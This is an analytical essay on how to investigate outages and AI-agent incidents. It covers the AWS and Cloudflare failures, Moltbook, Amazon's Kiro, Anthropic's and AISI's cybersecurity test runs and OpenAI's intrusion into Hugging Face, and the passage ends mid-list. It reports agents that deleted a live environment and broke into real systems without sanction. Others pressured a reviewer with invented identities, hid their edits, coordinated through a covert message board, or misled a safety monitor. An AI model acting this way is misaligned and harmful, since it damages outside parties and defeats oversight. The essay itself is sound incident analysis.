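Until then, many new virtual servers were running without a working network connection. AWS's load balancers test the machines behind them and stop sending traffic to any that fail. Because of the missing settings, healthy machines failed some tests and passed others, so the automation kept removing them and putting them back. This extra work slowed the testing system, which triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service.

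Engineers switched this failover off at 9:36, and AWS says this resolved the connection errors. Network settings kept arriving late for another hour, so the errors must also have depended on the automatic response to the delays. An investigator who looked only for overloaded machines might have missed this. Farahbakhsh and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier research on metastable failures, and describe an incident at a large gaming platform in which the failure appeared as repeated rises and falls in the number of active servers.

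AWS promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover and to test how EC2 recovers its leases. It also planned to limit incoming work to the system that sends out network settings, based on the length of that system's queue. These changes matter as much as the repair to the Enactors, because any long interruption of DynamoDB could make leases expire again.

Huang and colleagues write that the root cause of a metastable failure is emergent behaviour rather than a specific bug. That describes the lease failure fairly well, since renewing a lease and giving up on a slow attempt are both sensible rules. Engineers can still weaken the loop by changing particular rules, as AWS plans to do.

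### Cloudflare's errors that came and went

Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack. Shortly before 11:30 UTC on 18 November, websites that use the company's network began to show error pages. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the network then recovered and failed again, which is very unusual for an internal error but could happen if an attacker sent traffic in waves. Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely on other companies' equipment, also went down. A fault inside Cloudflare could not explain that, but an attacker might have targeted both. In the incident chat, staff worried that this was the next in a recent series of very large attacks.

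The status page had failed by coincidence. The changing error rate came from a file used by Bot Management, a Cloudflare product that estimates whether a request to a website comes from a program or a person. The file lists the features, or traits of a request, that the product's machine learning model uses. A database query generates a new version every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends each one to every machine in its network.

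At 11:05 Cloudflare had started changing permissions on this database so that users could see details of some underlying tables. The query looked up a table's columns using the table's name but did not specify the database. Where the new permissions applied, it found the columns in two databases and listed them more than once. Cloudflare's traffic software had a limit of 200 features, and its newer version crashed when the file exceeded that limit.

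The permissions change reached the database's machines gradually. When half the machines had it, each new file had roughly an even chance of being bad, so the network could work for five minutes and then fail for the next five. Once all of them had it, every file was bad and the errors became constant.

Cloudflare says that the file doubled in size, but that does not explain how it exceeded the limit. The model normally used about 60 features, and twice that is only 120, well below the limit. Elsewhere the company says that the number of rows "more than" doubled, so the file may have grown by a larger factor.

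Two observations could have led engineers to doubt early on that this was an attack. An attacker would have no reason to follow Cloudflare's five-minute schedule for new files, so engineers could have checked whether each failure began when a new file arrived. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) also reports that the errors pointed to a failure in processing requests rather than in the network connection. This is weaker evidence against an attack, because a flood of requests can also overload servers.

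The difference between customers on the old and new versions of Cloudflare's traffic software was more informative. Cloudflare was moving customers to the new version, and those still on the old one saw no error pages. Instead, all their traffic received a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked real visitors. An attack would be unlikely to affect customers differently depending on their software version and to disrupt bot scores in particular, but a fault in Bot Management would explain both.

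The engineers spent the first hour and a half on a storage service whose errors were only a consequence of the fault. By 13:37 they were confident that the Bot Management file was the trigger. At 14:24 they stopped producing new files and tested an older one, and by 14:30 they had sent it to the whole network and most services were working. Traffic recovered when a good file replaced the bad one, and the query explains how the bad one arose. Together these are strong evidence for Cloudflare's account, although engineers also restarted the traffic software.

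The main Cloudflare outage was an infrastructure fault. A single Cloudflare machine would have crashed on reading the faulty file even with no other machine on the network, whereas a single AWS Enactor would not have deleted its own plan. After the file was fixed, however, an interaction did cause a smaller problem. A backlog of login attempts, together with retries, overloaded Cloudflare's dashboard from 14:40 until engineers added capacity at about 15:30.

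### AI agents as first responders

In both outages, engineers had to find the fault and switch off some of the automation. Boris Tane argues that AI agents should now do most of this work, and has started a company based on the idea. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) summarises his proposal. Agents would respond first to every alarm and fix what they could. They would call a person only for problems they could not solve, having already collected the evidence.

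The AWS outage provides some support for this. Engineers needed about 15 minutes in the middle of the night to find the useful alarm among the hundreds going off. Long random identifiers in the records also slowed them down. An AI agent does not get tired and can compare large log files quickly. When the DynamoDB team studied the outage afterwards, it used Amazon's AI assistant Q to reconstruct the order of events from three sets of logs. Q also helped the team write its formal model and find where the code had departed from the design. Hochstein adds a theoretical argument for AI agents based on Ashby's law. Under this law, a control system must be more complex to handle more kinds of situation, and he considers AI agents complex enough to handle many.

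Hochstein worries that the same complexity makes agents hard for people to predict. Hochstein expects agents to resolve many incidents, then meet one they do not understand and make it worse by trying to repair it instead of calling for help. The engineers who arrive later would have to make sense of the original fault and everything the agents have done since, perhaps while the agents are still making changes. Hochstein thinks more capable models may not help, because their behaviour could become even more complex without becoming more like a person's.

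Hochstein bases this forecast mainly on a security incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which AI agents got around security controls in ways their operators had not expected. But the AWS outage shows how an agent could misdiagnose an operational fault. When Q analysed the logs, it identified a failure at 6:49:33 UTC, although the outage had begun at 6:48. According to Kazuya's transcript, Q had found an effect of the fault rather than its cause. The engineers noticed because they already knew when the outage had started. An agent with permission to make repairs might have spent the first minutes trying to fix the wrong problem.

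Repairs also add work to a system that may already be overloaded. Like the clients in the retry example, an agent that kept repeating a failed repair could prolong an outage after its original cause had gone. Tane's proposal guards against this only if agents recognise when to stop. A company could also set a fixed limit on attempts, much as engineers limit retries, and cut off the agents' access once a person takes over.

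To separate the original fault from the damage the repairs caused, investigators of such an incident would need a record of every action the agents took. They would also have to decide whether to blame a harmful repair on the agent or on the permissions it was given, which is the question in the dispute over Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro.

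## Moltbook: AI society or human prompting

When an incident involves AI agents, investigators also have to consider whether a person told an agent what to do. That question was the main dispute about Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote there, and people are only meant to watch. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours.

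Agents on Moltbook wrote about whether they were conscious, declared humanity obsolete and announced a religion called Crustafarianism, themed around crustaceans and moulting. "The humans are screenshotting us," one wrote, as The Common Reader's *Moltbook* reports. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity". Readers could easily take the posts for emergent behaviour, because the agents replied to one another in public while their owners' instructions were hidden. In a message reproduced by ForkLog, one owner claimed that his agent had built the religion while he slept. Huamani's early report, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (2026), noted that some people appeared to be posing as AI.

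### How a post came about

Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to files and tools on the owner's computer. A scheduler called the heartbeat wakes the agent at intervals, which for Moltbook are four hours or more, according to Li. The agent reads its notes from earlier sessions and a file describing its personality, then looks at recent posts and decides whether to write something.

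Owners could also prompt their agents at any time. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* describes prompts ranging from "Post about whatever you want" to text for the agent to post word for word, but points out that the comments came too fast for people to have written them all. Some posts may not have involved an agent, since anyone with an agent's access key could post in its name. Security researchers found that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts.

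A post about consciousness could therefore have come from the owner, from other agents' posts or from the model's training data. The default files may also have encouraged it. Moltbook's instructions suggested starting a discussion about AI life, and *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) quotes OpenClaw's template for the personality file: "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Lewis read the template some months after January, so its wording may have been different then. Posts that came from default files would be an infrastructure artifact, whereas posts that agents wrote only because of one another would be an emergent interaction.

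### Measuring the gaps between posts

Li tried to separate agents that acted on their own from agents that people were prompting, using 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents over 14 days. The method assumes that a scheduler produces even gaps between posts, while a person's prompts come at irregular times. It measures unevenness with the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap

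| Gaps between posts, in hours | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 5, 4, 3 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 1, 1, 20, 2, 1 | 5 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

Dividing by the mean makes an agent that posts every hour comparable with one that posts every day. Li left out comments, because agents often make them in reaction to something rather than on schedule. Only 9,838 agents, or 18%, had the five posts needed for a classification:

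| Coefficient of variation | Li's label | Share of classified agents |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 16.9% |

Li treats agents below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3%) and agents above 1.0 as human-influenced (54.8%).

Li then searched for the first post on each of six themes that had drawn attention. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from irregular agents, and the first post hostile to humans came from an agent in the mixed class, with a coefficient of 0.881. The timing of the agents that first wrote about secret languages or used the phrase "my human" did not show where those themes came from. Li concluded that people had driven most of the viral stories, partly because no theme had started with a clearly autonomous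 agent. But only 15.3% of classified agents were autonomous by this measure, so four agents picked at random would include no autonomous agents about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

### The 44-hour shutdown

Li had no set of posts known to be prompted, so the method needed another check. Promotional language and the owners' Twitter profiles were unrelated to timing. The remaining check was a natural experiment, which came about when the site went offline for what Li describes as 44 hours after a security flaw exposed the agents' access keys. The site restarted on 3 February with new keys, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

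Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. (Li does not explain why the overall figure is lower than the 54.8% above.) Li infers that people who had been prompting their agents came back first, which would mean that the timing classes do reflect human involvement. However, an owner who pays enough attention to reconnect an agent quickly may still leave it to write its own posts. Li also contradicts this inference by explaining that the share of regular agents rose to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February because scheduled agents resumed before human operators did.

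A bigger problem is that the shutdown affects the measure. Suppose an agent posted exactly every four hours for 14 days and missed only the 44 hours when the site was down. It would have 73 gaps of four hours and one of 44, which gives a coefficient of about 1.02, and Li's cut-offs would class it as human-influenced. Li removed gaps shorter than one second but describes no correction for the shutdown. Agents that posted soon after the restart probably included many that had been active before it, so the long gap alone could have made them look irregular, which would make the check partly circular.

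The length of the outage is also unclear. The start and end times in Li's methods section are almost 68 hours apart. Li also counts 101 comments on 2 February by four heavy commenters, although the site should have been down all that day. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found an unusually large number of agents whose last activity fell on the same date. As with the VIX spike, investigators need to check the record before using it to explain what happened.

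Li also argues that themes faded after the shutdown because they had depended on human effort. Posts hostile to humans fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.06%, and posts about consciousness fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. But "my human", a phrase in Moltbook's own instructions, fell from 17.2% to 4.4%, a steeper drop than for consciousness. Themes could evidently fade for reasons other than the loss of human prompting, such as a change in which agents were active.

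### What timing can show

Regular timing shows that a scheduler was running, but not that the content was free of human instruction. An owner can write "promote my coin" into an agent's files once, and the agent may follow that instruction on schedule for weeks. One group of 156 posts in Li's data, about minting a token called CLAW, scored 64% autonomous on Li's measure.

Irregular timing can have technical causes. According to Lewis, an agent may respond to a mention, retry after reaching a usage limit or stop because its owner's laptop is off. It may also wake without posting. If an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability p each time, its coefficient of variation is √(1 − p). An agent that posts half the time scores 0.71, which puts it in the mixed class even if nobody prompts it. To score below 0.5, it must post more than three-quarters of the times it wakes.

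The schedule also changed during Li's study. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of Moltbook's instructions and found that the interval fell from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent that followed both versions exactly, with ten four-hour gaps and then forty 30-minute gaps, would score 1.17.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also measured how regularly the 100 most active agents still running near the end of their 40-day study acted. Using a cut-off of 0.7, they classed 99 as irregular. The typical gap between these agents' actions was under four minutes, and often under one, far too fast for a person to keep up. The comparison with Li is inexact because Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts, but their result shows that a plainly automated agent can have irregular timing.

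A human may have prompted the first consciousness post in Li's data. The post discussed error correction in several fields, and Li thought it too sophisticated for an untrained system. That is weak evidence, since language models routinely write such text. The author was probably an agent called Dominus, which had a post on that subject at about that time. Lewis found that Dominus submitted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after another comment the same night. A program must have sent both comments, but Dominus's owner could still have told it what to discuss.

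The four heavy commenters show how automation and human direction can go together. EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone posted 131,399 comments, 32.4% of those Li collected in the first part of the study, almost all on 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person controlled all four accounts, although their comments were more varied than usual, which could point to several operators. In either case, software posted the comments, and a person had presumably decided to flood the site.

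The one-third figure also depends on which comments Li collected. Agents posted about 3.86 million comments in the 14 days, and the four accounts' known comments make up only 3.4% of that total. Li's collection of posts is also described as complete but cannot be, because Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, counted 356,389 posts from a token-trading scheme on 9 February alone, more than Li has for the whole period.

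### Whether the agents influenced one another

Some apparently social behaviour on Moltbook followed directly from the site's settings. On 8 February the site limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the average number of first-day actions fell by 88%. Advice had less effect than these limits. The instructions had long included advice to upvote good posts, but upvotes on comments rose only after upvoting became a step in the agents' checklist, and by only 10.7%. The site also changed in other ways at the same time, so this rise is weaker evidence than the drop after the limits.

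Most exchanges between agents were shallow. In 85.6% of the discussions that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined, no comment received a reply. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, describe "interaction without influence", in which agents did not measurably adapt their posts to feedback or to the agents they interacted with. By contrast, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found many of the statistical patterns known from human online communities. Such patterns are weak evidence of their cause, as were the price patterns that Johnson and colleagues tried to explain with crowded trading strategies.

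Feng and colleagues did find signs of influence. Agents tended to post more after their most upvoted post, but an agent that was becoming more active anyway would show the same pattern. Discussions with early conflict were also more likely to have conflict later. That could be contagion, or a provocative post could have drawn hostile comments from each agent separately. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) similarly warns that reply links show association, not causal intent. The reactions to the token-trading scheme are better evidence. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing it, about a third of them complaints, such as "my feed is 90% JSON blobs". An agent would be unlikely to write that without seeing other accounts' posts, unless its owner dictated it.

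The clearest case of influence is the spread of the word *isnād*, which refers to the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars use to authenticate a saying of the Prophet. An agent called AI-Noon, which served a Muslim household and had Sufi traditions in its instructions, wrote about *isnād* on 29 January. Within hours an agent called eudaemon_0 was using other religious terms that AI-Noon had introduced, and it soon applied *isnād* to checking who had written and audited a piece of software. Lewis found that by 8 February, 4,618 posts and comments from other accounts contained the word. Of these, 1,431 mentioned eudaemon_0 and 34 mentioned AI-Noon.

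Training data can explain why the agents knew the word, but not why so many used it on one site within days. The word's spread is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding, because an agent can borrow a term without changing much else about what it writes. The spread also involved both human instruction and interaction between agents, since AI-Noon's religious vocabulary probably came from the files its owner had set up.

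Passing on a word falls far short of acting together, as agents did in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026. To find out whether a person asked for a particular Moltbook post, an investigator would need the owner's prompts, the agent's files and its transcript (the record of what it read and did). Researchers studying the site from outside had none of these. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) notes that observers cannot see the prompts that configure each agent, and *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) acknowledges that its data cannot distinguish an autonomous agent from one that a person directs or operates.

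## Misconfiguration or the agent's own choice: Amazon's Kiro and Anthropic's test runs

Amazon and the AI company Anthropic were better placed than the outside researchers studying Moltbook to find out why an agent had acted as it did, because they ran the agents and controlled the logs. Both companies investigated damage done by their own AI agents, and both at first stressed a misconfiguration, a setting that differs from what its owners intended. The dispute was over how much of the damage was explained by the setting and how much by the agent's own decision. These incidents did not depend on agents reacting to one another.

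### Two accounts of the Kiro outage

Kiro is an Amazon coding tool that can change software and servers by itself. In February 2026, the Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026) blamed it for an outage in mid-December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the account, which came from four people familiar with the matter, AWS engineers let Kiro make some changes. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing service was interrupted for 13 hours. Employees also described an earlier outage involving another Amazon AI tool, Q Developer. One senior employee said engineers had let the AI resolve an issue without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

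Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". The engineer had been using a role, or set of permissions, broader than expected. In a statement quoted by The Stack, Amazon called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. According to Engadget, Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

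The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. Gizmodo reports that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but that this time it was working with an engineer who had broader permissions. In its reply, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had chosen to delete the environment, but it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Amazon also said that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", so the denial may be about what the incident affected rather than whether it happened.

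Neither side disclosed enough for an outsider to check its account. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and some employees were sceptical of AI tools that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use every week. Amazon, which sells Kiro, wrote an internal report on the outage, but in its public reply it did not say what the engineer asked Kiro to do, which permission was wrong or what Kiro did with it.

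### Would the outage have happened anyway?

Under the but-for test, the broad role and Kiro's decision to delete a live environment were both necessary causes. If the role had been as narrow as Amazon intended, Kiro's plan would presumably have gone to two reviewers, and at least one would probably have objected to the deletion. If Kiro had chosen a smaller repair, the broad role would have caused no harm that day.

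Amazon's best argument is that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. That is true, but to show that Kiro's involvement was a coincidence, Amazon would need evidence that other users of the role were about as likely to cause the outage. Suppose an engineer with the same role and task would delete the environment once in 1,000 attempts, and Kiro once in 20. The permission would still be wrong, but using Kiro would make the outage 50 times as likely.

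Amazon could estimate Kiro's rate by replaying the recorded situation, either unchanged or with one factor altered. It gave no such estimate in its reply.

After the outage, Amazon introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Peer review guards against both misconfiguration and a bad choice by the agent, because it limits what one engineer can allow and lets a second person reject a bad plan. The remedy therefore does not show which cause Amazon's engineers considered more important. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by AI agents.

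A similar dispute followed in March about outages on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that the reference was deleted before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. The deletion is weak evidence, because an editor could have been correcting a mistake or removing an embarrassment, but somebody at Amazon had evidently thought that AI played a part.

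### Anthropic's first explanation

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published much more. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into systems at Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes six runs in which Claude models gained access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

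Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where the model could look. The machines were in fact connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the exercises.

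Anthropic judged the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, in which the model itself behaves in a way its developers do not want. The harness is the software around the model. The company had given its models false information about where they were and then asked them to attack something. If the models believed this information, it explains most of what followed.

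The evidence for that belief was the models' written reasoning, and it differed between them:

| Model | What it wrote about its target | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target is a real company | Continued in all four of its runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | This may be the real internet, but is probably a simulation | Published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed |
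| An internal research model | The target is part of a simulation, then later a real company | Stopped after it recognised the company |

Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three, the research model, stopped on its own. The company thought this might mean more advanced models respond better, though it warned against concluding much from three incidents.

### What the replays changed

Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew its interpretation of what the models had believed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company's researchers should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". They had since replayed parts of the transcripts, altering the evidence shown to a model to see whether its next actions changed.

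Mythos 5 could recognise a real system. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident in isolation, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way.

The researchers then went back to the point just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. In July, Anthropic had assumed that the wrong setting caused a false belief, which then caused the attack. The replays undermine the second step, because weakening the belief hardly changed how often the model went ahead.

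Mythos 5's belief about whether the target was real still affected what it did. When it was told outright in a tool result that the machine was on the public internet, it never continued by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic calls this behaviour reckless, which fits the results better than an innocent mistake or a deliberate attack on a target the model knew to be real.

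Opus 4.7's behavior needs a different explanation. The model already accepted that the company was real, so further proof made no difference, but it assumed the company had agreed to take part. It acted against the company's system in 69% of unaltered replays. After the researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, it did so in only 23%, mostly just to read information. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero. The lack of instructions in the prompt about which systems were off limits therefore explains more of this incident than of Mythos 5's. Opus 4.7 was still careless, since it questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays.

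The research model's good behaviour may have been luck. When the researchers replayed its run from the point where it recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance of backing off, it would do so within a hundred actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If its decisions are closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth. Either way, a single run in which the newest model stopped can't show that newer models are safer.

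These methods have weaknesses. A model's written reasoning may leave things out, and its answers to later questions depend on the wording. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to one question, but in 27% when the researchers described the question as private. Anthropic also relied on language models to classify most of the results, and in longer replays a Claude model invented the responses of the outside systems. Anthropic was also studying its own product, but the reassessment made that product look worse, which is a reason to take the reassessment seriously.

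Written reasoning can mislead automated investigators in the same way. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions as dangerous, because the model's references to a simulation led it to classify the actions as harmless. When the researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

### Changing the model and keeping the setting

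No intrusion would have happened without the internet connection, so the misconfiguration passes the but-for test in every run. To apply the same test to the agents, Anthropic's researchers put other models into the transcripts just before the harmful actions and recorded how often each held back on its next turn:

| Transcript | Original model | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
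| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | About 85% |
| Research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | About 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | About 17% | Just under 50% | About 82% |

In the first transcript, the connection stayed open, but Opus 5 never took the step that Mythos 5 usually took, so the choice of model mattered a great deal. In the second, Opus 5 did no better than the original model, so the situation seems to have pushed at least some other models towards the same decision. Each test covered only one turn and began with another model's history, which may have influenced the result.

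In the second incident, the target machine had shut down automatically after 24 hours, which left the research model with an impossible task. When the researchers gave the model a command for ending such a task without penalty, it used the command in every replay that started from the shutdown. The lack of such a command was therefore another necessary condition for the incident.

Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident with a similar problem. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to quit, but a second misconfiguration stopped the quit command from working. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and also broke into an outside organisation's system.

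Blaming an incident on an agent's decision can lead back to a choice people made months earlier, because the model's developer may have been able to change its tendency to take risks. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released the version without the exercises, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy and partly because employees found the released version more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour, though it found no single root cause.

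### METR's inquiry

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. While collecting material for METR, Anthropic had already found the transcripts that its first search missed. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information.

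On 5 December 2026, METR's home page featured its investigation of the OpenAI incident but no findings from this inquiry. METR had published two other documents about Anthropic that autumn, on different questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on a report that Anthropic wrote in August. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for that assessment, so any report on the incidents is worth checking for redactions by the company.

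### The UK institute's tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in late July 2026, but its agents were supposed to have internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

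Some of these runs were also misconfigured. A mistake in the prompt made the agent believe that it could not solve the task within the intended limits. AISI thinks this encouraged the behaviour but does "not fully explain" it, because agents in other runs acted the same way with all the instructions they needed. AISI had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, since it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

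The differences between models also suggest that the agents' own choices were a cause. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and one of Sol's 35 (3%), while the other five models took none. However, the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. Some of the ten runs may therefore have gone wrong partly because an earlier one had, which would make emergent interaction a cause alongside the agents' individual decisions.

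AISI can't yet tell when the agents understood that they were affecting the real world. When somebody publicly challenged an agent's code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which suggests more than a simple misunderstanding. Anthropic reports no concealment in its own four incidents. METR may review AISI's case too, but the two organisations were still working out the scope when AISI published its report.

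### Why a true cause can be incomplete

A misconfiguration explains how an agent was able to do harm. It also explains why the harm happened if almost any agent with the same access and task would have caused it. That is usually a safe assumption for an ordinary script, which carries out fixed instructions. But an AI agent chooses among many possible actions, and Anthropic's replays show that two models in the same position can choose differently.

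There are good reasons to fix the permission setting first, although they do not show that it was the only cause. An engineer can correct a permission in minutes and verify the correction, whereas nobody can yet guarantee an agent's judgement. Security engineers restrict access so that safety does not depend on whoever holds it. Blaming the AI could also distract attention from the people who gave it too much access.

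Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, and cutting the connection would have prevented a repeat in that environment. But between 25 and 28 July, Mythos 5 took its unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests, where the connection was intentional. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) draws the same contrast between the two sets of tests. No correction to Anthropic's network could have prevented the AISI incident, but a more cautious model might have. Both organisations had switched off safeguards that normally come with the models, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

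In September Anthropic still described the configuration error as the "proximate cause", or immediate cause, but added that it had exposed a second failure, in the models' behaviour. Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage may also be true but incomplete, as Anthropic's first account was. Without Kiro's transcript or any replays, outsiders cannot tell how much it leaves out.

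## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Between 10 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the agents in Amazon's and Anthropic's incidents, they worked together through a message board they had set up without permission. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since May but treated them as separate faults, and the company did not connect its agents to the intrusion until 20 July.

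Two reports came out on 26 August. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers what the company's staff saw and did. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside study of the agents. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

### Warnings that looked like ordinary faults

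The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. But the agents all got software packages from the same server.

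The message board began in May, during training. An agent that could not find a file left a note on the package server asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had given its agents a shared credential for the server, so they could write there without breaking into anything. Over the next two months, OpenAI's staff came across the results several times:

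| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | OpenAI reports no response |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network | They traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue |
| 4 to 5 July | The package server failed under heavy agent activity, and agents had gained administrator access to it | They rebuilt the server, revoked credentials and blocked the flaw |
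| 17 July | News that an intruder had broken into Hugging Face | They asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity linked to the package server | They traced it to ExploitGym and began to stop the test |

Most of these responses were reasonable if each event was a separate fault. Agents in a hacking test can be expected to scan a network, and a server can fail under heavy load. The June response is harder to defend, because the staff who handled it had already found that agents were using the server as a message board. OpenAI therefore knew about the board a week before the outage, but it says that neither the board's existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders of the July response, who planned the repair.

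The repair erased the board as a side effect, and OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. The first runs in Wijk and colleagues' data began at about 21:00 UTC that day. By 16:01 the next day, agents were leaving messages on the rebuilt server. As in the self-sustaining outages described earlier, engineers had fixed the visible fault but not the process that would cause the next one.

Part of that process came from the model's training, which deleting the messages could not undo. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. It was trained while the first board existed, and OpenAI found that the training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvised communication. Willison (2026) had suspected on 8 August that training was the key to what went wrong. OpenAI's findings partly support him, although the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, not during training.

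### How two investigations met

Once the new board was running, agents found a way onto the internet and looked for anything that might help with their tasks. On 10 July, one of them found working credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and shared them on the board. Over the next three days, the agents used these credentials, together with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to get deeper into the company's systems. They copied private data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July.

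When OpenAI got in touch the next day, it thought of itself as a possible victim. It learned otherwise largely because agents went on to attack OpenAI's own systems. That attack played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion, but it set off the alert of 19 July. While following it up, investigators found an account with another company that the agents had used to store files. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so on 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again. The two companies then found three matches:

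- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation.
- The host name of OpenAI's package server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- The same third-party storage account appeared there too.

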